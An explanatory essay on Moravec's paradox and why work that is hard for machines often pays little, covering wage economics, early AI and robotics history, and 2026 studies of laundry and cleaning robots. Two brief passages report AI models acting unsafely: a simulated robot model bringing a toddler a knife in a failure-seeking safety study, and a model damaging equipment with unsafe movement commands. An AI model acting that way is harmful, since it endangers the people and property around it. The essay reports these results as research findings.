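# Moravec's paradox and the mismatch between wages and machine difficulty

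## What the paradox says and how pay is set

Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning is easy for machines while perception and movement are hard, the reverse of how these things seem to people. Writing software is among the better-paid kinds of office work, and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step jobs on their own) now do a great deal of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the AI company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026, and that output of code per person had risen. Cleaning up a kitchen after a meal, by contrast, is low-paid work, and in February 2026 no robot could do all of it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots can do, describes one machine that loads plates but not forks into a dishwasher, and another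 that wipes counters and scrubs a greasy pan.

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for so long that people don't notice the skill involved, whereas abstract thought is recent.

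The split can show up inside a single AI model. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 a set of tasks with a four-legged robot that teams of employees had attempted less than a year earlier. Working without human help, the model was about 20 times faster than the fastest team at everything the people had completed. Those tasks included desk work, such as finding out how to connect to the robot. Anthropic reported that the model still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely with the robot. In a later experiment, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through the same six everyday scenarios, first in writing and then at the controls of a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and the model Haiku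 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so that rate shouldn't be expected in a real home.

### Possible, reliable, affordable

"Hard for a machine" can mean that no machine can do the task at all, that machines do it but fail too often, or that they do it well enough but cost more than a person. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about automation.

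Laundry folding shows that being able to do a task is different from doing it reliably. Several companies have robots that fold laundry, but their reliability depends on the garment. Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA Robotics machine that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Its success rate was 99.4%, or about five failures. Robots from another company, Physical Intelligence, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. A commercial laundry might accept a 95% success rate, but a household may not think a robot is worth buying if it has to refold every fourth pair of jeans.

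Success rates also depend on how much of a job counts as one attempt. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, a digest of Stanford University's yearly report on AI, put leading models at or above human level in competition mathematics and robots at 12% on household tasks. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traced the low figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities on which the top team completed 12.4% of tasks. On RLBench, an older benchmark in a controlled simulation, the best method averaged 89.4%. Compounding failures can produce a gap this large. If a chore has 19 steps, each step works 89.4% of the time and one failure spoils the chore, the whole chore succeeds 0.894¹⁹ of the time, or about 12%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the arithmetic explains why a robot that looks competent in a short film may not be able to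 do an afternoon's work.

A buyer's cost per acceptable piece depends on the machine's speed as well as its price. It is the hourly cost of the machine and anyone who minds it, divided by the number of acceptable pieces the machine makes in an hour. Rivière and Denain price the humanoid robot made by the company Figure at $130,000, and it folds towels about five times slower than a person. If it lasts five years and runs 20 hours a day, the purchase price works out at roughly $3.60 an hour. Five robot hours replace one human hour, so this comes to about $18 for each human hour replaced. If the robot works only one eight-hour shift a day, the figure is about $45. Electricity, repairs and supervision are extra.

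At $18, automation saves money if the worker costs $25 an hour but loses money if the worker costs $15. Affordability, unlike the other two senses, therefore depends on wages. Of two tasks that are equally difficult for an engineer, the worse-paid one will look harder to automate simply because the worker is cheaper. Unless a comparison of wages with machine difficulty accounts for this, part of the mismatch will be an artefact of the measure.

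According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can currently perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but they cost no more than people for the same output in only 0.3% of job tasks.

Desk work also shows a gap between what machines can do and what they are used for. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, language models could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but recorded use of Claude covered 33%. Checking is one of the costs of turning a model's output into finished work, so an unreliable model can be expensive even if it costs little to run. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

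### What a wage measures

A wage is the price of one more hour of work, set by how many people can and will do that work and how much buyers will pay for a little more of it.

A hypothetical town laundry has six folding jobs, each enough to keep one person busy. The most urgent, folding sheets for the hospital, is worth $60 an hour to the customer. The next is worth $50, and so on down to $10 for a café's tea towels. All the folders are equally good. If five people are looking for this work, the laundry fills the five most urgent jobs, and the fifth brings in $20 an hour. Nobody can hold out for more than $20, not even the person folding the hospital's sheets, because the laundry could move the fifth folder to the sheets and lose only $20 an hour of business. Economists call this pricing at the margin, meaning that the value of the least urgent hour worked sets the price of all the others.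 The table shows the same laundry with different numbers of available folders. The wage bill is hours worked multiplied by hourly pay.

| People able and willing to fold | Hourly wage | Wage bill per hour | Worth of all the folding to customers, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $100 | $110 |
| 5 | $20 | $100 | $200 |
| 6 | $10 | $60 | $210 |

The folding is the same in every row, and equally hard. When a sixth folder arrives, customers get more than before, but the total wage bill falls by 40%. With two folders, the wage bill is as high as with five, but the town gets little more than half the benefit.

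In real labour markets, minimum wages, unions, licences and employers with few competitors all move pay away from this simple picture, as do public budgets in care work. Even so, difficulty or unpleasantness raises a wage only when it reduces the number of people able or willing to do the job. Importance raises a wage only when somebody with money wants another hour of the work and cannot easily get it.

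Adam Smith noticed the same gap in the prices of goods. In a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) reproduced by The Victorian Web, he separates "value in use", or usefulness, from "value in exchange", or what a thing will buy. Nothing is more useful than water, yet it buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the diamond water paradox* (2013) notes that the puzzle has been a staple of introductory teaching since Paul Samuelson included it in a 1948 textbook. The usual answer, which economists worked out about a century after Smith, is the same as in the laundry example. Where water is plentiful, the next litre goes to something trivial, such as rinsing a bucket. The price reflects the low value of that use, even for the litre that keeps a person alive. In a desert, water could easily cost more than diamonds, although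 neither good would have changed.

Cleaning and care are like water in this respect. A hospital without them would close within days, yet an additional cleaner is usually easy to find. Pay is still meaningful, and well-paid work is not merely ornamental. The hourly wage is the right figure for a manager choosing between one more hour of labour and a machine, but it doesn't measure how much the work matters in total or how much skill it takes.

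This suggests why jobs that are hard for machines might pay less than jobs that are easy for them. If Moravec was right, evolution equipped nearly everyone to see, grasp and walk, so jobs that require little else have a huge supply of possible workers and low wages. By his account, those abilities are also hard to copy in machines because evolution refined them over so long. Long division and contract law come naturally to almost nobody, so people who have mastered them are scarcer and better paid, but machines don't need evolved abilities to do them.

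The evidence only partly fits this story. *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin of Anthropic's study of language models, reports that workers in the occupations most exposed to these models tend to be better paid, which does fit. Exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work a technology could do, not a count of jobs lost. But Anthropic found that the workers most exposed to robots are lower-paid. Driving and warehouse jobs rank high in exposure, while robots still can't do most of the work in nursing and general repair. Within physical work, then, low pay is not a reliable sign that robots can't do a job.

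### Tasks, occupations and the wage bill

To compare pay with machine difficulty across a whole economy, researchers need a list of what people do at work, which they usually build from tasks. A task is a single piece of work, such as recording a patient's temperature, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks that one kind of worker normally does. A machine can therefore do part of an occupation without being able to do all of it. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* uses a nurse as its example and sorts the nurse's tasks into those that AI does not affect, those it helps with, those it takes over and those it creates.

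The standard list of job tasks for the United States is O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. The current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements and covers 1,016 occupation titles, about 920 of which have detailed data. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) explains that the information comes from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts. They rate each task for relevance, importance and frequency. O*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as supplemental if its relevance rating is below 67% or its average importance rating is below 3.0.

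Those ratings do not measure hours, and the database does not give a price for each task. Researchers take pay and employment from other official statistics and estimate how workers divide their week among tasks. Suppose 1,000 nurses each work 1,800 hours a year at $40 an hour and spend a tenth of their time on records. The wage bill for their record-keeping is then 1,000 × 1,800 × 0.1 × $40, or $7.2 million a year. This calculation values an hour of form-filling and an hour of lifting a patient at the same $40, because there is no separate market wage for either task. Unlike the wage bill for a whole occupation, which is based on pay records, the wage bill for a task therefore depends partly on the assumption that every task is paid at the same hourly rate.

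Wages matter to the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as broadly capable as people, because some definitions measure breadth by paid work. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". METR's own working definition covers only non-physical work, so it excludes jobs such as cleaning. Measuring "most" requires a unit, and the wage bill is an obvious candidate. Suppose a village has one programmer at $60 an hour and four cleaners at $15, all working the same hours. A machine that can do all the programming and none of the cleaning can do half the village's work by wage bill and a fifth of it by hours. If pay rose with machine difficulty, the higher figure would be fair credit for a harder achievement. Where better-paid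 work is easier for machines, the machine gets most of its credit for the work that was easiest to automate. That credit can also shrink, because a machine that programs cheaply adds to the supply of programming and can reduce programming's share of the wage bill.

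## Checkers programs and the Stanford Cart: where the claim began and how well it holds

The claim that better-paid work is easier for machines depends partly on whether Moravec was right about which tasks are easy for them. He drew his evidence from two kinds of research that began in the years after the Second World War. Programs that played games and proved theorems did well early on, but robots that had to see where they were going still struggled to cross a room in 1979.

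### Early programs and early robots

By 1958, Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program at IBM that adjusted its own method of scoring positions. It was good enough to beat a Connecticut champion, as Moravec recounts in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The first full chess program, from the same period, played very badly. By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University had reached grandmaster level, according to Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991).

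In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described two early programs that did students' work. One, from 1956, found proofs in mathematical logic that college students thought quite hard. The other, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965, solved some school algebra problems set in ordinary English. It used a couple of hundred facts about words, such as that "is" usually means "equals", but had no information that "age" and "old" concern time.

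STRIPS was a planning program from around 1970. Its users gave it a description of the situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, with the conditions each action required and the changes it caused. If the goal was to get a block into the next room, STRIPS would pick an action with that result, such as pushing the block through the door. That action required the robot to be beside the block and the door to be open, so STRIPS treated those conditions as new goals. It kept working backwards in this way until it reached conditions that already held.

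STRIPS did the planning for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute whose surroundings contained only simple, uniformly coloured blocks. Even there, according to Moravec's *Robot* (1998), Shakey needed hours at best to form and carry out a plan for pushing blocks around.

The Stanford Cart, the subject of Moravec's doctoral thesis, operated in more varied surroundings. It was the size of a card table and carried a television camera, with a radio link to a large computer. The Cart rolled about a metre, stopped and took nine pictures from slightly different positions. By comparing them, the program estimated the distance to a few dozen points on nearby objects. It then calculated how far the Cart had moved since its last stop and planned a path around the obstacles. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) reports that each such cycle took 10 to 15 minutes.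 The Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour, about a thousandth of a person's walking speed.

The Cart's computer did about a million calculations a second, so each metre of travel took 600 to 900 million. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, according to a figure Moravec gave later. With the computation the Cart needed to travel one metre, such a program could have examined roughly 38,000 to 56,000 positions.

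In its last week of trials the Cart made three long runs of about 20 metres each. The two indoor runs were nearly perfect, although a fading battery cut one short. Outdoors the program lost track of the Cart's position, and the Cart ran into a cardboard obstacle. The program tended to track the sharp edges of shadows, which moved by up to half a metre between stops. It detected every chair but missed plain white cardboard shapes about half the time. Shakey's vision program, by contrast, worked only among plain shapes.

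Minsky had a similar experience in the late 1960s with a robot that built towers from children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), describes the hundreds of small programs that he and his colleagues needed for seeing, grasping and moving. They found many everyday problems more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. One example was knowing not to reuse a block already in the tower. This takes common sense rather than eyesight or dexterity, so Minsky's claim was broader than Moravec's. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote. The roboticist Rodney Brooks acted on this idea in the 1980s by setting out to build machines that sensed and acted without separate reasoning.

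### Why old skills might be hard to copy

Moravec explained the gap by the age of the skills. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who rejects the explanation, reproduces the key passage of *Mind Children* (1988) in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026). In seeing and moving, Moravec wrote, "we are all prodigious olympians", whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". With the details he added in 1991, the argument has four steps:

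1. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving well, so evolution organised large parts of the brain efficiently for those tasks.
2. Every person has these skills, and so do most animals. People therefore take them for granted.
3. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have refined it. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but nobody could tell until computers gave them some competition.
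4. An engineer who wants to match people at seeing has to match a highly refined system. An engineer who wants to match them at logic has to match only a clumsy one.

People are clumsy at arithmetic. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating pi to 707 digits by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. By 1989 a computer had calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that a brain with its neurons rewired as arithmetic circuits would out-calculate the early computers a millionfold.

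Moravec was already arguing from animals in his thesis. In an appendix, he pointed to the octopus, which moves fast, sees well and can pull a cork out of a bowl to reach a lobster, while most other molluscs are slow, nearly blind shellfish. The comparison supports a link between movement and intelligence, but it doesn't show that skills that evolved long ago are the hardest for engineers to reproduce.

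### The computing estimate and the rising water

By 1998 Moravec had put numbers on the argument. He began with the retina, because scientists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million patches of an image, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS.

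Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. At chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. The 1991 paper's estimate for the whole brain was ten times lower, and in 2000 Moravec called the extrapolation risky.

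The estimate does explain why the Cart was so slow. From 1960 to 1990 most AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a thousandth of what matching a retina requires, while arithmetic and checkers required far less. So perception was hard because it needed more computing than researchers could afford, and it would become easier as computers got cheaper. Moravec expected a $1,000 machine to reach 100 million MIPS during the 2020s.

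He pictured human abilities as a landscape that water is slowly flooding. The height of the land is how hard a skill is for machines, and the water level is how far computers have got. The picture implies this order:

| Height | Skills | How far the water had risen by 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowlands | Arithmetic, rote memorisation | Flooded from about 1950, displacing human calculators and record clerks |
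| Foothills | Chess, theorem proving | Water arriving: a program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Peaks | Locomotion, hand-eye coordination, social interaction | Dry, with flooding expected within another half-century |

In this picture, everyone has the skills on the peaks, while only a few people have any given skill on the lower ground. This fits the explanation that some jobs pay little because many people can do them.

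Two parts of the picture have held up less well. Chatbots now hold fluent conversations, yet robots cannot clear up a kitchen, so at least the verbal part of social interaction did not belong on the same peak as hand-eye coordination. Hardware on the scale Moravec asked for has also arrived. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, with Moravec's figure at the bottom of the range, and compares it to a single H100, a chip for AI data centres. Such a chip costs far more than $1,000, but leading laboratories own many of them and still can't build a robot that does housework as well as a person, so computing power wasn't the only thing missing.

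### Erdil's revision: a small genome and low variance

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted Moravec's observation but explained it differently. He starts from how little information people inherit. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and storing the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each can hold at most 750 megabytes. Erdil puts the figure at 400. Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's learned connections.

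The human genome therefore cannot encode what people know about seeing and walking. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and each child has to learn the rest. Moravec also observed in his 1998 paper that the human genome, unlike an insect's, cannot specify every neural connection, but he didn't use this to revise the paradox.

Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. The best AI systems already had at least as much computing power as the brain and far more data, so wherever people still did better, the brain had to have better algorithms. He expects evolution to have produced these only for skills that are both old and very important for survival or reproduction. Animals have communicated for a very long time, but being good at it helps little when the rest of the species is bad at it,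 and computers now exchange information far faster than people do. General reasoning matters to people, but it is too recent for evolution to have produced better algorithms for it.

The claim about data is the weak point, because it holds for text but not for robots, which have far fewer recorded movements to learn from. Folding a shirt calls on old, refined skills, and there is also little data on it, so we can't tell from its difficulty which matters more. If data is the main obstacle, a company that collected enough of it could make rapid progress on a very old skill.

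Erdil also explains why the paradox is surprising. When a skill matters greatly for survival, selection removes the variants that do it badly, and people end up about equally good at it. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as somebody else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so a task that nearly everyone does about equally well looks easy. On this account, that is why people wrongly think chess is harder than language and language is harder than controlling muscles.

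The rule that follows is that, among people with the same amount of training, the wider the gap between the median person and the best, the earlier machines should take over the task. Holding training constant matters because practice also creates gaps. Erdil offers the rule as one signal among several and calls the whole picture speculative. Combined with the availability of data, it gave him these predictions:

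| Work | Expected | Erdil's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research | Early | New skill, large gaps between researchers; good data is scarce, but people or machines can produce more |
| Software engineering | Early | New skill, substantial gaps, abundant code to learn from |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Large gaps, abundant examples, little bearing on survival |
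| Parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Early in part | Very large gaps, but little data and social and legal reasons to keep a person in the post |
| Car repair, plumbing, surgery | Late | Heavy demands on perception and dexterity |

Mathematics and software did come early. Schaal has since built an index of occupations based on Erdil's account. The last row matters for any argument about pay because it groups surgeons, who are among the best-paid workers, with plumbers and mechanics. Erdil also doesn't expect working in person to protect a job by itself. Teachers and pharmacists generally work in person, but he sees no complex perception or movement in their work.

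### Narayanan's objection about the choice of tasks

Moravec and Erdil both assume that there is a pattern to explain. Narayanan doubts this and says that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. But it is hard to decide which tasks belong in the sample. Narayanan argues that AI researchers think mostly about tasks where people and machines differ, and overlook the many where they don't. The multiplication example in this table is Erdil's, and the rest are Narayanan's.

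| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web; multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting stock prices; picking hit songs |

Programmers handle thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, but these are too dull to discuss. Tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work because hardly anyone makes progress on them. Soccer, which is easy for people but hard for machines, is interesting because people prove that it can be done, while web search, which machines do far better than people, is worth a lot of money. If researchers remember only tasks like these last two, the paradox will look true even if it is false.

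A made-up sample of 100 tasks shows how strong the effect can be. In it, 40 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines fairly well, with a correlation of +0.6. If we keep only the 20 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, the correlation becomes −1, which looks like a perfect case of the paradox even though the full sample shows the opposite.

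The same table shows a problem with Erdil's rule. Nearly every adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the median player is almost as good as the best. The gap is small because the game is too simple for anyone to excel at, not because evolution refined the skill. Low variance can come from the simplicity of a task as well as from strong selection, and the rule would wrongly put tic-tac-toe among the last things machines learn.

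Allen Newell, who had helped write the 1956 theorem-proving program, raised a related doubt in a history of the field's disputes published five years before *Mind Children* (Newell 1983). He described how researchers had split into two camps by about 1965. The AI camp worked on games, proofs and puzzles, and the other worked on recognising letters, speech and images. The AI researchers thought recognition was intellectually shallow. In reaction, Newell wrote, a "myth" grew up that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals were very difficult. He too traced the belief to the way researchers had divided the tasks.

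### Narrow reasoning and the case of vision

Narayanan objects to the evolutionary story on the grounds that reasoning had not been easy for machines. Programs like STRIPS worked in small worlds with complete rules but failed on real problems. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which defenders of the paradox agree is hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the older abilities it depends on.

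Moravec had conceded much of this. He wrote in *Mind Children* that reasoning works only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it. In 1991 he claimed parity between computers and people only in "very narrow areas of rational thought", a restriction that the popular version of the paradox leaves out. He illustrated this narrowness with a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

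Moravec's evidence can also be explained by how predictable each task was. Checkers is abstract and predictable, with fixed rules, while the Cart's task was physical and full of surprises, such as moving shadows. Comparing them can't show whether robots had trouble because the work was physical or because the setting was unpredictable. Factory robots help separate the two explanations. By 1991 they were spot-welding and spray-painting cars, which is physical work in a setting that engineers have arranged for the machine. Their success suggests that unpredictability accounts for a good part of the difficulty.

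Narayanan uses computer vision as an example of a skill that went from hard to easy for machines. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips suddenly became much better at recognising objects in pictures, although the main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. The paradox didn't help predict when this would happen, and Narayanan concludes that it is just as useless for predicting when robots will improve. He thinks it has made people too relaxed about robotics and too alarmed about superhuman reasoning. He suspects that a lack of checkable answers holds machines back in reasoning.

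The breakthrough is weaker evidence against Moravec's own account, in which a lack of computing power held back machine vision, because graphics chips supplied that power. Recognising objects is also only part of seeing, as the misreadings in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot simulations suggest. But machines learned to recognise objects well before they could write working software from a description, so anyone who expected all perception to come after all reasoning would have been wrong.

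### What survives

A narrower version of Moravec's claim holds up. How hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine, and automation of work that involves handling varied objects in untidy places has so far lagged behind automation of work with text and symbols. How long ago a skill evolved may be part of the reason, but scarce data and unpredictable settings would produce much the same lag, and engineers can do something about both. A laundry, for example, can sort its garments before a robot handles them.

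A fair test would need a list of tasks that AI researchers did not choose. O*NET's task statements come closer than most examples in the debate, but the database doesn't measure how hard each task is for a person of average ability with a fixed amount of training, and pay doesn't measure this either. The list is also biased, because it describes work that people are still paid to do. It mostly leaves out tasks that machines took over long ago, such as calculating by hand, and tasks that nobody can do. Anyone comparing wages with machine difficulty therefore has to look at jobs that machines are only beginning to do, before those jobs drop off the list too.

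## Folding laundry and cleaning homes

Robots have barely begun to take over laundry and cleaning, so people still do both jobs for low pay. The median hourly wage in May 2024 was roughly $16 to $17 for laundry workers, housekeepers and janitors, compared with almost $24 for all occupations, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Sixteen years of folding towels

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had never seen before. The robot picked up a towel, turned it in front of its cameras until it found the corners, then spread it out and folded it. It succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, but each took about 25 minutes.

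In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to two robot arms and had it fold towels. They gave it a video of the task but no other training for it. Astra examined camera images, wrote short programs to work out where to grip, and revised its plan after seeing the result of each movement. With sequential movements, it folded five out of five towels, averaging 51 minutes and $24 in model fees per towel. With simultaneous movements, it folded three out of five, and the successful attempts averaged 21 minutes and $7. A person who earns $16 an hour and folds one towel a minute costs about 27 cents per towel.

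The reliable version therefore took twice as long per towel as the Berkeley robot had 16 years earlier. But the Berkeley program was built for towels, whereas Astra used the same kind of set-up to assemble parts, turn dice to a chosen number and throw objects at a target as well. Machines built for one item have become much faster. The DYNA machine that folded more than 850 napkins in a day took about 100 seconds per napkin.

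Vision-language-action models fall between these two approaches. They are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers train them largely on recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person controlling the robot. Physical Intelligence released one called π0 in October 2024 and its successor, π0.5, in April 2025. The company's videos show robots folding clothes from a dryer and tidying rooms in homes that were not in the training data.

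### Films, products and measured tests

A film of a robot doing a chore shows that it succeeded at least once, but not how many attempts came before or who chose the shirt. Tests with a fixed list of tasks and number of trials have found much lower success rates than such films suggest. *HEIR* (2026), which tested robot models in everyday household scenes, reports that publicly available models often failed so badly that scoring them would have been uninformative. The researchers trained the models further on recordings from the same setting, then tried three of them on 20 real pick-and-place tasks, three times each. The models succeeded 37%, 60% and 68% of the time, on tasks far simpler than folding.

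In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple tested π0.5 on 12 tabletop tasks with a real robot arm, without training it further. It succeeded in 30 of 108 trials. It put a cube and a banana in a bowl in all nine attempts, but never put all the lemons and an orange on a plate. Sometimes it repeatedly gripped and dropped the right object without finishing the task.

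The first home robots make up for such failures with human help. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot, and offered remote operators for chores it had not learned. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo that month, an operator controlled everything it did. In early 2026 Weave Robotics offered a stationary laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, for about $8,000. The company said a load would take 30 to 90 minutes and its staff would correct the robot remotely when it got stuck. A neatly folded shirt is therefore poor evidence of what the robot can do alone unless the company also publishes how often a person stepped in.

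### Why the work is hard

A mug is rigid, so six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, but a shirt has no fixed shape. Each part can bend separately, most of a crumpled shirt is hidden, and every tug rearranges it. A robot has to work out what it is holding before it can fold it, which is why the Berkeley robot spent so much effort finding corners.

Rigid objects cause trouble too, mainly at the moment of contact. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which nine general-purpose models each controlled a pair of real robot arms. One task was to stack bowls that were too wide to grip except by the thin side wall. The gripper gave almost the same reading when it held a bowl as when it had closed on nothing. The better models lifted the bowl to check. Weaker ones often misread the number and wasted moves regripping a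 bowl they already held securely.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the exact action at which attempts went wrong. Astra stated an aim for each movement and later classified the failures on 12 sets of manipulation tasks. In most sets, the most common problem was failure to grasp or keep hold of an object. Three in five of these failures happened as the gripper closed, typically because it pinched only an edge or closed slightly above or beside the object. In a further 9.5%, the robot went on lifting or carrying with an empty gripper. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for only 0.2% of all failed actions. The shares are approximate, because Astra's judgement of whether an action had succeeded matched that of human annotators in only 79% of test cases. Still, the gap between positioning errors and wrong choices is too large for labelling errors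 to explain.

People solve the contact problem by feel. A robot can do something similar with a soft fingertip containing a small camera that photographs how the surface deforms. But soft surfaces wear out, and a laundry robot would drag its fingertips across zips and damp seams all day. A harder fingertip lasts longer but is less sensitive. Engineers therefore need hands that are sensitive enough to detect a slipping sleeve and tough enough to last thousands of loads.

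Homes also vary more than commercial laundries. A laundry can buy identical towels, keep the lighting constant and bolt the robot to the floor, while a home robot has to handle new furniture, clutter and clothes in every house. The robot changes too. Leet and colleagues had to deal with arms that sagged and cameras that were not quite where they appeared to be, and all nine models made mistakes as a result.

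More training data would help with much of this, but robot data is scarce. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg described the shortage as a 100,000-year gap, roughly the time a person would need to read all the text used to train a large language model. InternW0-Δ, one of the specialised models in Du and colleagues' study, was trained on a little over 20,000 hours of open data, or about two and a quarter years of non-stop activity. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't record how hard people squeeze objects. Goldberg said in an interview quoted by Scientific American that they also lack the detailed motions, and that it is very hard to recover three-dimensional movement from a flat picture.

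### What small failures do to a long chore

Suppose tidying a kitchen takes 200 steps, such as gripping a cup or opening a drawer. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure spoils the job, the robot completes 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of kitchens. At 99.9% per step it completes about 82%. To complete 99% of kitchens, it can fail only about once in 20,000 steps.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can notice a mistake and try again. In Du and colleagues' study, half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action, and Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of all failures. If the kitchen robot succeeds at 99% of steps and recovers from failures at that rate, it has a failure it cannot repair about once in 236 steps and completes about 43% of kitchens instead of 13%. If it recovered from nine failures in ten, it would complete about 82%, the same as if it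 failed a tenth as often but could not recover.

These figures somewhat overstate how well a real robot would do. Du and colleagues counted a recovery even if the attempt later failed for another reason. Astra recovered from most missed grasps, but from only about one in three cases where a held object didn't line up with its target. Retries also take time, and a robot that drops a wine glass can't try again. In the study, attempts with no failed actions succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for those with one or two failed actions.

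### General-purpose models at the controls

Until 2026 most roboticists expected a language model to plan the work and a specialised network to move the arm. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the specialised network in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. A language model, Astra, chose each target position for the robot's grippers, and ordinary geometry software turned those targets into joint movements. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, Astra scored higher than all 40 specialised models on the public ranking. Studies with simulated touch sensors and with a real arm soon found larger leads.

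| Test | Setting | General-purpose model | Best specialised model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, 42 tasks | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra, 22.5% | 19.3% |
| UniVTAC, 8 tasks with touch | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra, 93.8% | 70.9% |
| OpenViTac, 11 tasks with touch | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra, 81.8% | 68.7% |
| Apple's 12 tabletop tasks | Real arm | Claude Opus 5.5, 96.3% | 45.4% |

Astra narrowly won on RoboDojo, but its results varied widely by task. On open-ended tasks, such as picking out an object described in the instructions, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the best-ranked specialised model. On tasks that required precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the specialised model 17%. Astra almost never built a tower or poured liquid into a cup successfully, which some specialised models often did. It also received a written description of each task and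 its scoring, which the other models did not. Two other general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, succeeded less than 2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe movement commands and damaged equipment.

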